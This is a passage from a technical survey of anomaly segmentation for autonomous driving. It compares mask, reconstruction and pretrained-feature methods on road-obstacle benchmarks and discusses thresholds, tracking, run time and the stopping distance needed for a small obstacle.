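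The score depends on the ratio of α to β, not on the total evidence. A kerb pixel with α = β = 20 has a membership of 0.5, and so does an unfamiliar pixel with α = β = 1.2. If their masks have the same class probability, they get the same score, although only the unfamiliar pixel lacks evidence. Using the total evidence instead gave an AuPRC of only 12.8% on the Fishyscapes Lost & Found images, compared with 66.6% for the full score.

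Much of the benefit seems to come from how Schmidt and colleagues select training pixels. For each mask, they take 75% from the pixels with the least evidence and choose the rest at random. Without this selection, AuPRC on the same images fell to 23.1%. Mean IoU on Cityscapes was 77.0%, close to the 77.3% of ordinary Mask2Former.

With the same ResNet-50 backbone and no stand-ins, Prior2Former did better than RbA, EAM and Mask2Anomaly on RoadAnomaly21. It reached an AuPRC of 58.6% and an FPR95 of 46.3%, but the comparison used only the ten validation images. Its training also had to include variations in brightness and colour, because different lighting, especially in the sky, could otherwise produce high anomaly scores.

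### Results with and without stand-ins

The mask methods with results on the main SegmentMeIfYouCan test images compare as follows. F1 is the component score averaged over cut-offs.

| Method | Stand-ins | RoadAnomaly21: AuPRC | FPR95 | F1 | RoadObstacle21: AuPRC | FPR95 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RbA | No | 86.1% | 15.9% | 42.0% | 87.8% | 3.3% | 50.4% |
| RbA | Yes | 90.9% | 11.6% | 46.8% | 91.8% | 0.5% | 60.9% |
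| Mask2Anomaly | Yes | 88.7% | 14.6% | 48.6% | 93.3% | 0.2% | 69.8% |
| EAM | Yes | Not given | Not given | Not given | 92.9% | 0.5% | 75.6% |

Even without stand-ins, RbA has a slightly higher AuPRC on both sets than maximized entropy, which uses them. Stand-ins still help RbA, especially by reducing its false positive rate on road obstacles from 3.3% to 0.5%. EAM has the best F1 but a slightly lower AuPRC than Mask2Anomaly, so the ranking depends on whether a developer cares more about pixels or objects. Shoeb and colleagues list a higher AuPRC (95.1%) but a lower F1 (57.4%) for RbA with stand-ins. Their figures may come from a later version.

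Mask2Anomaly also did well when Rai and colleagues scored known and unknown classes together. On StreetHazards, its open-mIoU was 59.8%, compared with 45.8% for DenseHybrid. Mask2Anomaly used a Swin backbone, which may account for part of the gain.

### Separating unknown objects from each other

*Open-set panoptic segmentation* labels the known parts of a scene and gives each unknown object its own mask. This is what a planner would need to track the sheep in the example by Gasperini and colleagues. The usual measure is *panoptic quality* (PQ):

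PQ = average IoU of matched objects × TP / (TP + ½FP + ½FN)

A predicted mask matches an object if their IoU is above 50%. Suppose there are three sheep of equal size. The network outlines one with an IoU of 80% and merges the other two into one mask, which matches neither. There is one match, one false mask and two missed sheep, so PQ is 0.8 × 1 / 2.5, or 32%.

Mask2Anomaly looks for unknown objects in the area that known masks leave uncovered. It splits this area into connected patches. If a patch overlaps strongly with one of the network's masks, it compares how evenly that mask's probabilities are spread over scenery classes and over countable ones. It reports an unknown object if the spread is less even over the countable classes. Rai and colleagues tested this on COCO photographs after removing the labels of some classes from training. PQ for the unknown objects was 24.3% with 5% of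 the classes removed and 14.6% with 20% removed.

Prior2Former groups uncertain pixels that have similar features. On the German street scenes of the PANIC benchmark, it reached a PQ of 52.9% for unknown objects, compared with 21.6% for the previous method. OoDIS, which adds labels for separate objects to Lost and Found and the SegmentMeIfYouCan images, was much harder. Prior2Former's average precision there was 3.2%, compared with 0.2% for the earlier method by Gasperini and colleagues. Mask2Anomaly, using stand-ins for unknown objects, reached 13.7%, and UGainS, which also uses SAM, reached 25.2%.

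For Lost and Found, Schmidt and colleagues set the uncertainty threshold two standard deviations from the training average. They used 3.5 standard deviations for the SegmentMeIfYouCan images because unusual scenes raised the uncertainty everywhere. A vehicle would need some way to make this adjustment while driving.

### Absorbed objects and missed small objects

A mask method fails when a mask for a known class covers the unknown object. If the car mask in the earlier example covered the mattress with a membership of 0.97 and had a 98% probability for car, the mattress's RbA score would be −0.74, almost the same as for asphalt. Because a mask tends to cover a whole object, a later step may find no suspicious pixels.

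Nayal and colleagues found that RbA missed large parts of some tractors and boats, which resemble known vehicles, and confused distant animals with pedestrians. It also labelled a toy car on the road as a real one, an understandable error that would give the planner the wrong size or distance for the object. Mask2Anomaly missed a trailer and a carriage for similar reasons, and it performed poorly in low light and bad weather.

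Small objects are also easy to miss because the feature map is coarse. RbA can detect an object without a separate mask for it, but only if the road mask leaves a hole where the object lies. In Nayal's version of Mask2Former, the feature map has a quarter of the image's width and height, so an obstacle 10 pixels wide spans only two or three positions, and the road mask can easily cover it.

More queries and higher resolution may help. Nayal and colleagues found that AuPRC rose with the number of queries for both large and small objects. Schmidt and colleagues needed 200 queries to get enough valid masks on the SegmentMeIfYouCan images. On Lost and Found, Prior2Former's PQ for unknown objects rose from 11.2% on reduced images to 22.1% on full-size ones.

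A method can also miss obstacles despite a good AuPRC. In the comparison by Shoeb and colleagues, RbA with stand-ins has an AuPRC of 79.3% on Lost and Found, slightly above DenseHybrid's 78.7%, but its FPR95 is 22.6%, compared with 2.1% for DenseHybrid. To catch 95% of the obstacle pixels, RbA has to flag more than a fifth of the road, probably because the road mask covers some of the obstacles.

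## Rebuilding the image and looking for differences

A small obstacle mislabeled as road is still visible in the photograph. Reconstruction methods create an image of how the scene would look if the labels were correct or the road were empty, then search for places where it differs from the photograph.

### Drawing the scene from its labels

Early versions used an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses an image and then restores it. The hope was that an autoencoder trained on ordinary roads would restore unfamiliar objects badly. Lis, Nakka and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting the Unexpected via Image Resynthesis*, found that autoencoders instead tend to return a slightly worse copy of the whole image, whatever it contains. Their own method therefore hides the photograph from the network that draws the new image:

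1. A segmentation network labels every pixel.
2. A generator draws a street scene from the labels alone. It learned to do this from Cityscapes photographs and their label maps.
3. A *discrepancy network* compares the photograph, the new image and the labels, and gives each pixel an anomaly score.

If the segmentation network labels the mattress as road, the generator receives an unbroken area of road labels and draws asphalt. If the network labels it as a car, the generator draws a car. In both cases, the area containing the mattress in the photograph looks different in the new image. The segmentation network stays unchanged.

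### The discrepancy network

Subtracting one image from the other does not work, because a label map leaves out most of a scene's appearance. It marks a region as a car but does not record the car's colour. Suppose the generator redraws a white car of brightness 230 as a dark one of brightness 60, and replaces a grey mattress of brightness 130 with asphalt of brightness 105. The difference is 170 for the car and only 25 for the mattress. The 19 Cityscapes classes also include no lane markings or shadows, so the generator has to invent the details of the road surface.

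The discrepancy network learns which differences matter without seeing any unknown objects. Lis and colleagues took the correct label maps from Cityscapes and gave randomly chosen objects a different known class, for example relabeling a car as a person. The generator then drew each scene from the altered map. The original photograph still showed the car, so the network learned to mark that region as a discrepancy.

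In the examples that the team shows, the network marked people whom the segmentation network had missed and did not mark those whom the segmentation network had labelled correctly. It was therefore not marking every object, which was a risk because only objects change labels in this training. It also raised false alarms on known things with an unusual appearance, such as a dark sky and an odd fence.

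### SynthCP's feature comparison

Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Synthesize then Compare*, replaced the discrepancy network with a formula. Their method, SynthCP, runs the segmentation network on both images and compares the two feature vectors at each pixel, f from the photograph and g from the new image:

score = 1 − (f · g) / (|f| |g|)

The score is 0 if the vectors point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. A white car and a dark car should have similar features, so a difference in colour affects the score less.

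Generators also leave visual artefacts, which raise the score in correctly labelled regions. SynthCP therefore uses the comparison only where the highest softmax probability is 99.9% or less, and elsewhere sets the score to one minus that probability. On StreetHazards, this filter cut FPR95 from 46.0% to 28.4% and raised AuPRC from 8.1% to 9.3%. Maximum softmax alone had an FPR95 of 33.7% and an AuPRC of 6.6%, so the overall gain was small. With the filter, unknown objects that the network mislabels with very high confidence again get low scores. If the network labels an unknown object as road with a probability of 99.95%, the object's score is 0.0005, however much the two images differ.

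### SynBoost's uncertainty maps

Swapping labels imitates only one of the errors a segmentation network makes. *Pixel-wise Anomaly Detection in Complex Driving Scenes* (Di Biase, Blum and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes three. The network can give the whole object one wrong class, split it into a patchwork of classes, or blend it into the background. Resynthesis has trouble with patchworks because the generator draws noisy label regions badly, which makes the comparison unclear. Uncertainty scores are usually high for patchworks but low when the network is confidently wrong.

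SynBoost, the team's method, combines the two signals. Its comparison network also receives maps of softmax entropy, the gap between the two highest probabilities, and how much the two images differ in the features of a general image network. For training, the team added the void regions of Cityscapes as examples of anomalies, which they acknowledge gives up the advantage of needing no outlier data. Finally, SynBoost averages the network's output with the maps, using fixed weights.

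The team measured these changes on the Fishyscapes Lost & Found validation images, averaging five training runs:

| Version | AuPRC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Resynthesis with better segmentation and generator | 6% | 48% |
| SynBoost's comparison network, label swaps only | 15% | 63% |
| With void regions in training | 39% | 64% |
| With uncertainty maps as input | 58% | 66% |
| With the final averaging | 55% | 40% |

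The void regions contributed about as much to AuPRC as the uncertainty maps did. Only the final averaging brought FPR95 below that of the original method. Di Biase and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence in the comparison network.

### Painting over the road

A method that only has to find road obstacles does not need to redraw the whole street. Lis, Honari and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Road Obstacles by Erasing Them*, erase parts of the road and have an *inpainting* network fill each gap to match its surroundings. The new image then shows the actual road surface, including cobbles or the shadow of a tree, instead of a typical Cityscapes road. The method works as follows:

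1. Take the drivable area from a segmentation network.
2. Erase the road inside a window of 200 × 200 pixels and fill it in, using the surrounding 400 × 400 pixels as context.
3. Move the window so that it overlaps the previous one by 70%, and repeat.
4. Average the results for each pixel, giving more weight to windows centred near it.
5. Compare the photograph with the inpainted road, using a discrepancy network.

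The windows must overlap because the inpainting network can rebuild an obstacle if part of it remains visible outside the window. With a new window every 60 pixels, at least one will fully enclose any obstacle up to 140 pixels wide and high. No window can enclose an obstacle wider than 200 pixels, such as a mattress directly in front of the car.

The filled-in road never matches the original exactly, especially at road markings and on rough surfaces. To train the discrepancy network, the team pasted people, vehicles and traffic signs from elsewhere in Cityscapes onto the road. They also blurred the images and added noise so that the network would not react to every coarse texture. Adding noise raised AuPRC from 77.7% to 84.7% on the team's own daylight images but lowered it from 65.7% to 55.3% in snowfall.

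The method can't find an obstacle that the segmentation network leaves out of the drivable area. On the Fishyscapes Lost & Found test images, FPR95 was 1.0% with the true road outline and 99.1% with a predicted one. In one example, the network classified an obstacle near a vehicle's shadow as background. Lis and colleagues argue that such misses are safe because the car will not plan a path outside the predicted road, but that is true only if the planner uses the same road outline.

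Shoeb and colleagues' survey describes JSRNet, which adds a reconstruction module to a fixed segmentation network. The module learns what road looks like and reconstructs only the road. DaCUP extends JSRNet to represent several kinds of road surface. It also uses inpainting to remove false alarms, since a suspicious region is probably ordinary road if the method can rebuild it from its surroundings.

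### Diffusion on images and on features

A *diffusion model* learns to remove noise from data, and can generate new images by starting with noise and removing it step by step. *Anomalies by Synthesis* (2025), which deals with off-road navigation, uses such a model to remove whatever in the camera image does not fit the training scenes, while keeping the other pixels as close to the original as possible. It then compares the edited image with the original. The diffusion model needs no training specific to anomalies, so a developer can use an existing one.

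Galesso, Schröppel and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion for Out-of-Distribution Detection on Road Scenes and Beyond*, avoid generating an image. Their method, DOoD, applies diffusion to the features that a segmentation network computes for each small patch of the photograph:

1. Add random noise ε to a patch's feature vector.
2. Have a small network, trained only on features from known scenes, predict the noise.
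3. Measure how far the prediction e points away from the true noise: score = −(e · ε) / (|e| |ε|).
4. Repeat with 25 noise levels and add up the scores, giving more weight to stronger noise.

For a familiar patch, the network can separate the noise from the feature. Suppose the noise has two components, 3 and 4. A prediction of 3.3 and 3.8 points in almost the same direction as the noise and scores −1.00. For an unfamiliar patch, the prediction might be 4 and −1, which scores −0.39. The final anomaly score is an average of this score and the segmentation network's energy score.

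Because the method works with features, it does not have to reproduce colours or lane markings, but it gives only one score per patch, which is coarse for small obstacles. Other feature models have had mixed results. *Embedding density* estimates how common a pixel's features are in the training data. In the 2021 SegmentMeIfYouCan results, it reached an AuPRC of 37.5% on RoadAnomaly21 but only 0.8% on RoadObstacle21, whose road surfaces differ from those in Cityscapes.

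### Benchmark results from 2021 to 2025

Chan and colleagues included three image reconstruction methods in the first round of SegmentMeIfYouCan. Maximized entropy, which uses outlier exposure, is shown for comparison:

| Method (2021) | RoadAnomaly21: AuPRC | FPR95 | RoadObstacle21: AuPRC | FPR95 | Lost and Found: AuPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resynthesis | 52.3% | 25.9% | 37.2% | 4.7% | 57.1% |
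| Road inpainting | Not tested | Not tested | 52.6% | 47.1% | 83.0% |
| SynBoost | 56.4% | 61.9% | 70.3% | 3.1% | 81.8% |
| Maximized entropy | 85.5% | 15.0% | 85.1% | 0.8% | 77.9% |

On the two new datasets, the reconstruction methods had a higher AuPRC than every other method except maximized entropy. On Lost and Found, road inpainting and SynBoost also beat maximized entropy. Chan and colleagues say the discrepancy network limits these methods' performance.

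The 2025 survey by Shoeb and colleagues lists newer methods beside the old ones:

| Method (2025) | RoadObstacle21: AuPRC | FPR95 | F1 | Lost and Found: AuPRC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resynthesis | 37.7% | 4.7% | 8.4% | 57.1% | 8.8% |
| SynBoost | 71.3% | 3.2% | 37.6% | Not given | Not given |
| JSRNet | 28.1% | 28.9% | 11.0% | 74.2% | 6.6% |
| DaCUP | 81.5% | 1.1% | 46.0% | 81.4% | 7.4% |
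| DOoD | 64.3% | 2.6% | 24.1% | 79.5% | 3.7% |

DaCUP performs best of these methods on RoadObstacle21, but worse than PixOOD and RbA, even when RbA uses no stand-ins. JSRNet does much worse on RoadObstacle21 than on Lost and Found, which suggests that it learned the look of German city roads. DaCUP largely corrects this weakness by representing several surfaces. On Lost and Found, DaCUP and DOoD have a slightly higher AuPRC and a much lower FPR95 than RbA with stand-ins.

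DOoD does best when unknown objects are large and can appear anywhere in the scene. On RoadAnomaly21, it reached an AuPRC of 90.8% and an FPR95 of 8.4%, both better than RbA's results without stand-ins. Galesso and colleagues attribute its weaker results on obstacles to the low resolution of its score maps.

### When the generator can rebuild the unknown

Reconstruction methods assume that a generator trained on known scenes cannot reproduce an unknown object, which is not always true. Autoencoders copy objects they were never trained on, and the inpainting network completes an obstacle from a visible part. Galesso and colleagues found the same problem with features. When they replaced DOoD's small network with a U-Net, the usual design for image diffusion, AuPRC on Road Anomaly fell from 84.7% to 67.3%. The U-Net also takes neighbouring patches as input, so it could infer the features inside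 an unknown object from those around them. Its scores were often right at the object's edge but too low in the middle.

Detection therefore depends on how much information about the object reaches the generator, not on whether the generator saw such objects in training. Label maps remove most of this information, but a wrong label can still be close enough for the generator to produce something similar to the object. In the 2019 experiments, the segmentation network labelled animals as people and a load of hay as vegetation, and the discrepancy network missed both. Lis and colleagues point out that the vehicle could still detect from the labels that something was there.

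The rebuilt image may also contribute less than it seems to. In the inpainting study, Lis and colleagues retrained the discrepancy network with parts of the method changed or removed. The figures are AuPRC on their own obstacle images:

| Version | Daylight | Snowfall |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 84.7% | 55.3% |
| Image drawn from labels instead of inpainting | 69.9% | 53.9% |
| No rebuilt image, two copies of the photograph | 81.9% | 31.7% |
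| Plain subtraction, no discrepancy network | 15.3% | 28.8% |

In daylight, the network did almost as well when it compared the photograph with itself, and an image drawn from labels made it worse. The network must have learned from the transplanted objects what an obstacle on a road looks like, much as in outlier exposure. In snowfall, both kinds of rebuilt image helped a great deal, probably because they gave the network a reference when the road looked unfamiliar. The snowfall set has only 55 frames from one sequence, so the size of this benefit is uncertain.

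Xia and colleagues made a similar comparison on Cityscapes for the related task of finding ordinary segmentation errors. Adding the synthesized image raised AuPRC from 52.2% to 55.5% for one segmentation network and from 48.8% to 50.0% for another.

### Run time

*Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* describes reconstruction methods as effective but too computationally demanding for real-time use. SynBoost took 1,514 milliseconds per image on a 2017 desktop graphics card, during which a car at 120 km/h travels 50 metres. But a slow segmentation network took 1,256 milliseconds of that, and generating and comparing the images took the other 258.

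A faster segmentation network and generator cut the total time to 175 milliseconds, or about 6 metres of travel, but also lowered AuPRC on the Fishyscapes Lost & Found validation images from 55.1% to 36.0%. Both versions compare the images at a quarter of their original width and height, so they can easily miss small obstacles, as mask methods do.

Road inpainting adds computation in a different way, since about 11 overlapping windows cover a typical road pixel. Diffusion methods that rebuild their input must remove noise one step at a time. DOoD avoids this by processing all its noise levels at once. Using five levels instead of 25 lowered its AuPRC on Road Anomaly only from 89.1% to 86.1%.

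## Comparing segmentation methods, setting a threshold and meeting the time budget

Reconstruction methods are slow, and most are less accurate than the best mask methods. The table compares the families of methods. Each pair of figures is AuPRC and FPR95 in percent, and F1 is the component score.

| Family | Method | Stand-ins | RoadAnomaly21 | RoadObstacle21 | RoadObstacle21 F1 | Fishyscapes Lost & Found |
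|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel scores | Maximum softmax | No | 28.0 / 72.1 | 15.7 / 16.6 | 6.3 | 5.6 / 40.5 |
| | Maximized entropy | Yes | 85.5 / 15.0 | 85.1 / 0.8 | 48.5 | 30.0 (test) |
| | RPL | Yes | 83.5 / 11.7 | 85.9 / 0.6 | – | 54.0 (test) |
| Reconstruction | DaCUP | No | – | 81.5 / 1.1 | 46.0 | – |
| | DOoD | No | 90.8 / 8.4 | 64.3 / 2.6 | 24.1 | – |
| Masks | RbA | Yes | 94.5 / 4.6 | 95.1 / 0.1 | 57.4 | – |
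| | Mask2Anomaly | Yes | 88.7 / 14.6 | 93.2 / 0.2 | 69.8 | 69.4 / 9.5 |
| | EAM | Yes | 93.8 / 4.1 | 92.9 / 0.5 | 75.6 | – |
| | UNO | Yes | 96.3 / 2.0 | 93.2 / 0.2 | 77.7 | 81.8 / 1.3 |
| Pretrained features | PixOOD | No | 68.9 / 54.3 | 88.9 / 0.3 | 50.8 | 40.6 / 8.9 |
| | LR | Yes | – | 92.0 / 0.2 | 78.4 | – |
| | UEM | Yes | 95.6 / 4.7 | 94.4 / 0.1 | 43.3 | – |
| | SAFe | No | 95.9 / 4.1 | 95.5 / 0.04 | – | 81.3 / 11.0 |

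Most of the figures come from comparisons by Shoeb and colleagues, by Hölle and colleagues, and by Delić, Runtas and colleagues (2026) in *SAFe*. The Fishyscapes figures are for the validation images unless marked "test". UNO extends EAM with a query trained to respond to stand-ins. UEM adds a separate module that compares how well a pixel's features fit the stand-ins and the known classes.

SAFe, the newest method, uses frozen features from DINOv3 to learn how common each feature vector is within each known class. SAM 3 then outlines regions, and SAFe averages the anomaly score within each one. Finally, SAFe prompts SAM 3 to find "road", "sidewalk", "terrain", "vegetation" and "sky", and gives those areas the lowest anomaly score in the image.

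Figures from different papers do not always match. Hölle and colleagues list an AuPRC of 96.4% for PixOOD on the older Road Anomaly set, while Delić and colleagues list 66.4%, presumably because they used different versions or scoring areas. Methods also differ in their training data. Hölle and colleagues note that EAM and UNO trained on extra street scenes from Vistas and took stand-ins from a more varied dataset than COCO.

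### Which tracks are close to saturation

Both main SegmentMeIfYouCan tracks are close to saturation in AuPRC. On RoadAnomaly21, nine of the ten methods that Delić and colleagues compare score between 92.9% and 96.3%. The set has only 100 images, so a few of them could change the ranking. On RoadObstacle21, eight of the ten methods score above 91%. Fishyscapes Static is even closer to saturation, with SAFe scoring 99.6% on the validation images.

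Small differences in FPR95 matter on RoadObstacle21 because obstacles cover so little of the road. SAFe's FPR95 of 0.04% corresponds to about 88% precision at 95% recall, and EAM's 0.5% corresponds to about 36%.

Component scores leave much more room for improvement. UEM has a higher AuPRC than LR on RoadObstacle21, but its F1 is 35 points lower. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) reports a best F1 of 48.7% among the methods it compares on RoadAnomaly21. Separating unknown objects from each other is also unsolved. On OoDIS, SAFe's average precision is 41.7% for the road obstacle images and 32.6% for Fishyscapes Lost & Found.

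AuPRC on Fishyscapes Lost & Found also still has room to improve. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* raised Mask2Anomaly's AuPRC on the test images from 46.0% to 69.5% by adding features from a model trained on images and text. SAFe's filtering with SAM 3 raised AuPRC on the validation images from 60.4% to 81.3%, but it also raised FPR95 from 2.5% to 11.0%. The filter therefore improved the overall ranking but made the hardest obstacles more difficult to detect.

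### ISSU and the effect of place, camera and light

Laskar, Vojíř and colleagues (2025), in *A Dataset for Semantic Segmentation in the Presence of Unknowns*, built ISSU to test these methods on crowded roads in India. It has 3,436 training and 762 validation images without labelled anomalies, and two test sets:

- **Static:** 980 images collected in the same way as the training images.
- **Temporal:** video clips from a consumer dashcam, with 21,118 frames, of which 1,140 have labels.

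Both test sets have labels for the 19 Cityscapes classes and for anomalies, so they can be used to measure how rejection affects known classes. An anomaly must lie on the road or within about two metres of it. Examples include tyres, animals, traffic cones, piles of sand and deep potholes. Auto-rickshaws fit no Cityscapes class, but the annotators marked them void rather than anomalous because they are common.

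The table compares the results of training three methods on ISSU and on Cityscapes, using the same test images. AuPRC and FPR95 are in percent. RbA uses stand-ins.

| Area scored | Method | Trained on ISSU: static | Trained on ISSU: dashcam | Trained on Cityscapes: static | Trained on Cityscapes: dashcam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole scene | RbA | 79.1 / 3.9 | 37.7 / 29.4 | 56.4 / 80.7 | 24.6 / 91.6 |
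| | PixOOD | 20.3 / 39.4 | 6.2 / 56.5 | 11.4 / 73.7 | 4.8 / 80.7 |
| | SAFe | 58.8 / 17.7 | 54.2 / 19.0 | 32.1 / 16.9 | 28.7 / 20.4 |
| Road only | RbA | 95.8 / 1.7 | 57.2 / 33.7 | 76.1 / 68.9 | 37.9 / 87.9 |
| | PixOOD | 93.1 / 4.3 | 83.1 / 10.1 | 92.3 / 5.1 | 84.3 / 10.8 |
| | SAFe | 95.8 / 1.5 | 87.4 / 4.4 | 93.8 / 1.7 | 85.8 / 4.8 |

RbA does very well on images like those it was trained on but loses much of its accuracy when the camera or the country changes. PixOOD and SAFe, which use frozen pretrained features, are much more stable on the road. Laskar and colleagues attribute the smaller effect on the road to roads looking similar everywhere. The dashcam clips come from a different collection, so the drop may be partly due to the change in scenes as well as the change of camera.

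False alarms also lower the score for known classes. When RbA is trained on ISSU, setting the threshold to catch 95% of unknown pixels lowers its known-class score on the static images from 72.9% to 67.8%. When it is trained on Cityscapes, the score falls from 57.5% to 11.9%, because the method flags most of the scene as unknown.

Low light has a similar effect, although AuPRC hardly shows it. On the static set, RbA's AuPRC falls only from 79.6% in clear daylight to 75.4% in images with night, rain, fog or dawn, while its FPR95 rises from 3.4% to 74.4%. Most unknown pixels still rank high, but the lowest-ranked few are hard to separate from the known scene.

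Object size affects the methods differently. The table shows component F1 on the static set after training on ISSU, with size given as the side of a square of equal area:

| Object size | PixOOD | EAM | RbA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 to 16 pixels | 22.4% | 17.2% | 11.9% |
| 16 to 48 pixels | 43.6% | 39.7% | 32.7% |
| 48 to 112 pixels | 51.2% | 73.7% | 71.4% |
| Over 112 pixels | 20.3% | 68.2% | 69.9% |

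PixOOD detects small objects better than the two mask methods, but they do better on large ones, which PixOOD often covers only in part. On the dashcam images, RbA beats PixOOD only for objects over 112 pixels. The breakdown by size seems to leave out most false alarms. Over all sizes in daylight, PixOOD's F1 on the static set is 2.3%, compared with 22.1% for RbA, so its advantage on small objects comes with far more false alarms.

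### Setting a threshold from ordinary driving

The thresholds behind all these FPR95 figures depend on the test labels. A developer can set one without labelled unknown objects by fixing the number of false alarms instead:

1. Record ordinary driving with the vehicle's own camera, on the kinds of road where the system will operate.
2. Run the complete method on the recordings, including any filters.
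3. Choose a limit, such as one false object per hour.
4. Use the lowest threshold that stays within the limit.
5. Place obstacles on a closed road and measure how many the method detects at each distance.

Someone still has to check the objects flagged in step 4, because a few may be real. The staged obstacles in step 5 measure recall but do not set the threshold.

The limit on false alarms should count objects instead of pixels. In an image of 2,048 by 1,024 pixels, a false-positive rate of 0.001% still allows 21 wrong pixels, enough for a false obstacle in every frame. Low false-alarm rates also take a long time to measure. If false alarms occur independently, it takes three hours without one to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one per hour.

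PixOOD and LR each include a way to set a threshold. SAFe sets its threshold for separating objects by maximizing pixel F1 on validation images, so it requires labelled anomalies.

Other methods avoid setting a threshold by hand. *Segment Every Out of Distribution Object* (2024) turns anomaly scores into prompts for a general segmentation model, which outlines the objects. *Language-Guided Open-World Anomaly Segmentation* (2025) gets its anomaly mask directly from a model that matches pixels with text descriptions. Both methods still make a yes-or-no decision, so their false alarm rates need the same test on ordinary driving.

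### Carrying a threshold to a new city or camera

A threshold that works in one city can raise too many alarms in another, even if the scores still separate known from unknown objects. Suppose the scores of known pixels follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and those of unknown pixels follow one with a mean of 4 and the same standard deviation. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of the known pixels and catches 95% of the unknown ones.

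A new camera then raises the scores of known pixels by 1 and leaves those of unknown pixels unchanged. The same threshold now flags 9% of the known pixels. Raising the threshold to 3.33 brings the false alarms back to 1% but reduces recall to 75%. Unlabeled recordings from the new camera are enough to make this correction, but they can't restore the lost recall.

ISSU shows how large this loss can be. Laskar and colleagues also measured recall after resetting the threshold on each test set to flag 5% of the known pixels. On the static images, RbA caught 95.9% of the unknown pixels after training on ISSU and 78.9% after training on Cityscapes. On the dashcam images, the figures were 76.6% and 54.4%. These results assume an ideal correction, and the experiments do not show how many false alarms an uncorrected threshold would cause. In LiDAR, Yan and colleagues use a fixed threshold to turn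 anomaly scores into an "unknown" class.

A developer can also adapt the network itself. Shoeb and colleagues describe ATTA, which estimates whether an image comes from an unfamiliar setting and, if so, adjusts the network. This nearly doubles the computing time. Adaptation could also teach the network to treat an unknown object as normal if the object stays in view.

### What video and tracking add

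Tracking easily removes false alarms that appear in one frame and disappear in the next. Suppose a method detects an obstacle in 80% of frames and raises a false alarm at a given spot in 5%. If the software reports an object only when the method detects it in at least three of five frames, the detection rate rises to 94% and the false alarm rate at that spot falls to 0.12%.

This calculation assumes that errors in different frames are independent, but they often aren't. A model may flag a manhole cover as unknown in every frame, or miss a low piece of timber in every frame until the car is close. Tracking helps mainly with errors that come and go between frames.

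The car also travels further while the system collects more frames. Five frames at 25 images per second span 0.16 seconds, in which a car at 100 km/h travels 4.4 metres. At OoDDINO's 3.5 images per second, they span 1.1 seconds, or 32 metres.

There is little direct evidence of the benefit on street scenes. Laskar and colleagues compared only methods that process single images, so ISSU's temporal results do not measure tracking. They released the unlabelled frames for research on adapting models while driving. They also list two earlier video datasets, SOS and WOS, made for tracking and retrieving unknown objects. These have 1,129 and 938 labelled images, all from daytime scenes with little traffic, and their evaluation covers only the drivable area. Delić and colleagues name consistency across video frames as future work for SAFe.

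### PixOOD in real time

Many of the most accurate methods are too slow for a car. SAFe takes 7.7 seconds per image on an Nvidia RTX A6000, a workstation graphics card, and SAM 3 accounts for three quarters of that time. A car at 100 km/h travels 214 metres in 7.7 seconds. RbA, EAM and UNO use a backbone with about 200 million parameters, which Shoeb and colleagues consider impractical for real-time use in vehicles.

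De Martino, Aromolo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-Time PixOOD*, set a target of 25 images per second and made three changes:

- They replaced the large DINOv2 model with its smallest version.
- They moved the final scoring step from the main processor to the graphics processor. The original method computed each class in turn, while the new one looks up the score in a precomputed grid of 200 by 200 points per class.
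- They compiled the whole method with TensorRT, Nvidia's software for running trained networks efficiently.

They measured it on a desktop graphics card, the RTX 4060, and on the Jetson AGX Orin, a computer for robots and vehicles. Both columns of running times use the small DINOv2 model:

| Hardware | Image width | Before | After | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson AGX Orin | 640 pixels | 240 ms | 13 ms | 75 |
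| Jetson AGX Orin | 896 pixels | 448 ms | 28 ms | 36 |
| RTX 4060 | 640 pixels | 109 ms | 5.5 ms | 182 |
| RTX 4060 | 896 pixels | 206 ms | 12 ms | 80 |

The times exclude loading and normalizing the image. On the Orin, the graphics processor used 0.44 joules per image at the smaller size, compared with at least 1.80 before.

Moving the scoring step changed AuPRC by less than 0.15%. With the small DINOv2 model, PixOOD reached an AuPRC of 87.5% and an FPR95 of 1.8% on Lost and Found, so the smaller model did not noticeably reduce accuracy. But these accuracy results are for full images 2,048 pixels wide, while the speeds are for images less than half that width. De Martino and colleagues tested smaller images only on railway scenes with inserted obstacles, where AuPRC fell from 43.6% at a width of 1,792 pixels to 39.5% at 640. With DINOv3, which uses larger patches, it fell from 56.8% to 10.6%.

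Scoring the whole image instead of only the road lowered AuPRC on Lost and Found to 0.2% and raised FPR95 to 70%. Obstacles cover about 0.12% of the image, so this AuPRC is close to chance. Part of the drop may be due to the labels, because the original annotations do not identify unknown objects off the road. Even so, a vehicle that uses this version needs a reliable road outline to suppress alarms outside the road.

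### A 20 cm object at 100 metres

Speed gained by shrinking the image makes distant obstacles harder to see. In a camera image, an object's height in pixels is

height in pixels = focal length in pixels × real height / distance

Cityscapes images are 2,048 pixels wide, and their camera typically has a focal length of 2,260 pixels. A box 20 cm high and 100 metres away would therefore appear 2,260 × 0.2 / 100 ≈ 4.5 pixels high.

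The distance a car needs to stop is

stopping distance = speed × delay + speed² / (2 × deceleration)

At 100 km/h (27.8 m/s), a vehicle travels 14 metres during a half-second delay, which has to cover processing the images, confirming the object and building up brake pressure. Braking then takes another 55 metres on a dry road or 96 metres on a wet one, assuming decelerations of 7 m/s² and 4 m/s² respectively.

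| Distance to the box | Height in the full image | Height in an image 640 pixels wide |
|---|---|---|
| 110 m (needed to stop on a wet road) | 4.1 pixels | 1.3 pixels |
| 100 m | 4.5 pixels | 1.4 pixels |
| 69 m (needed to stop on a dry road) | 6.6 pixels | 2.0 pixels |

On a wet road, the car can't stop in time even if it detects the box at 100 metres. On a dry road, it has 31 metres to spare, but when it has to react, the box is still smaller in the image than the smallest objects that ISSU scores. A lens with twice the focal length would double the box's height in pixels and roughly halve the field of view.

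DINOv2's patches are 14 by 14 pixels. In the full image, the box doesn't reach 14 pixels in height until the car is 32 metres away. If the car reacted only then, it would still hit the box at about 80 km/h on a dry road.

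## Why object detectors treat unknown objects as background

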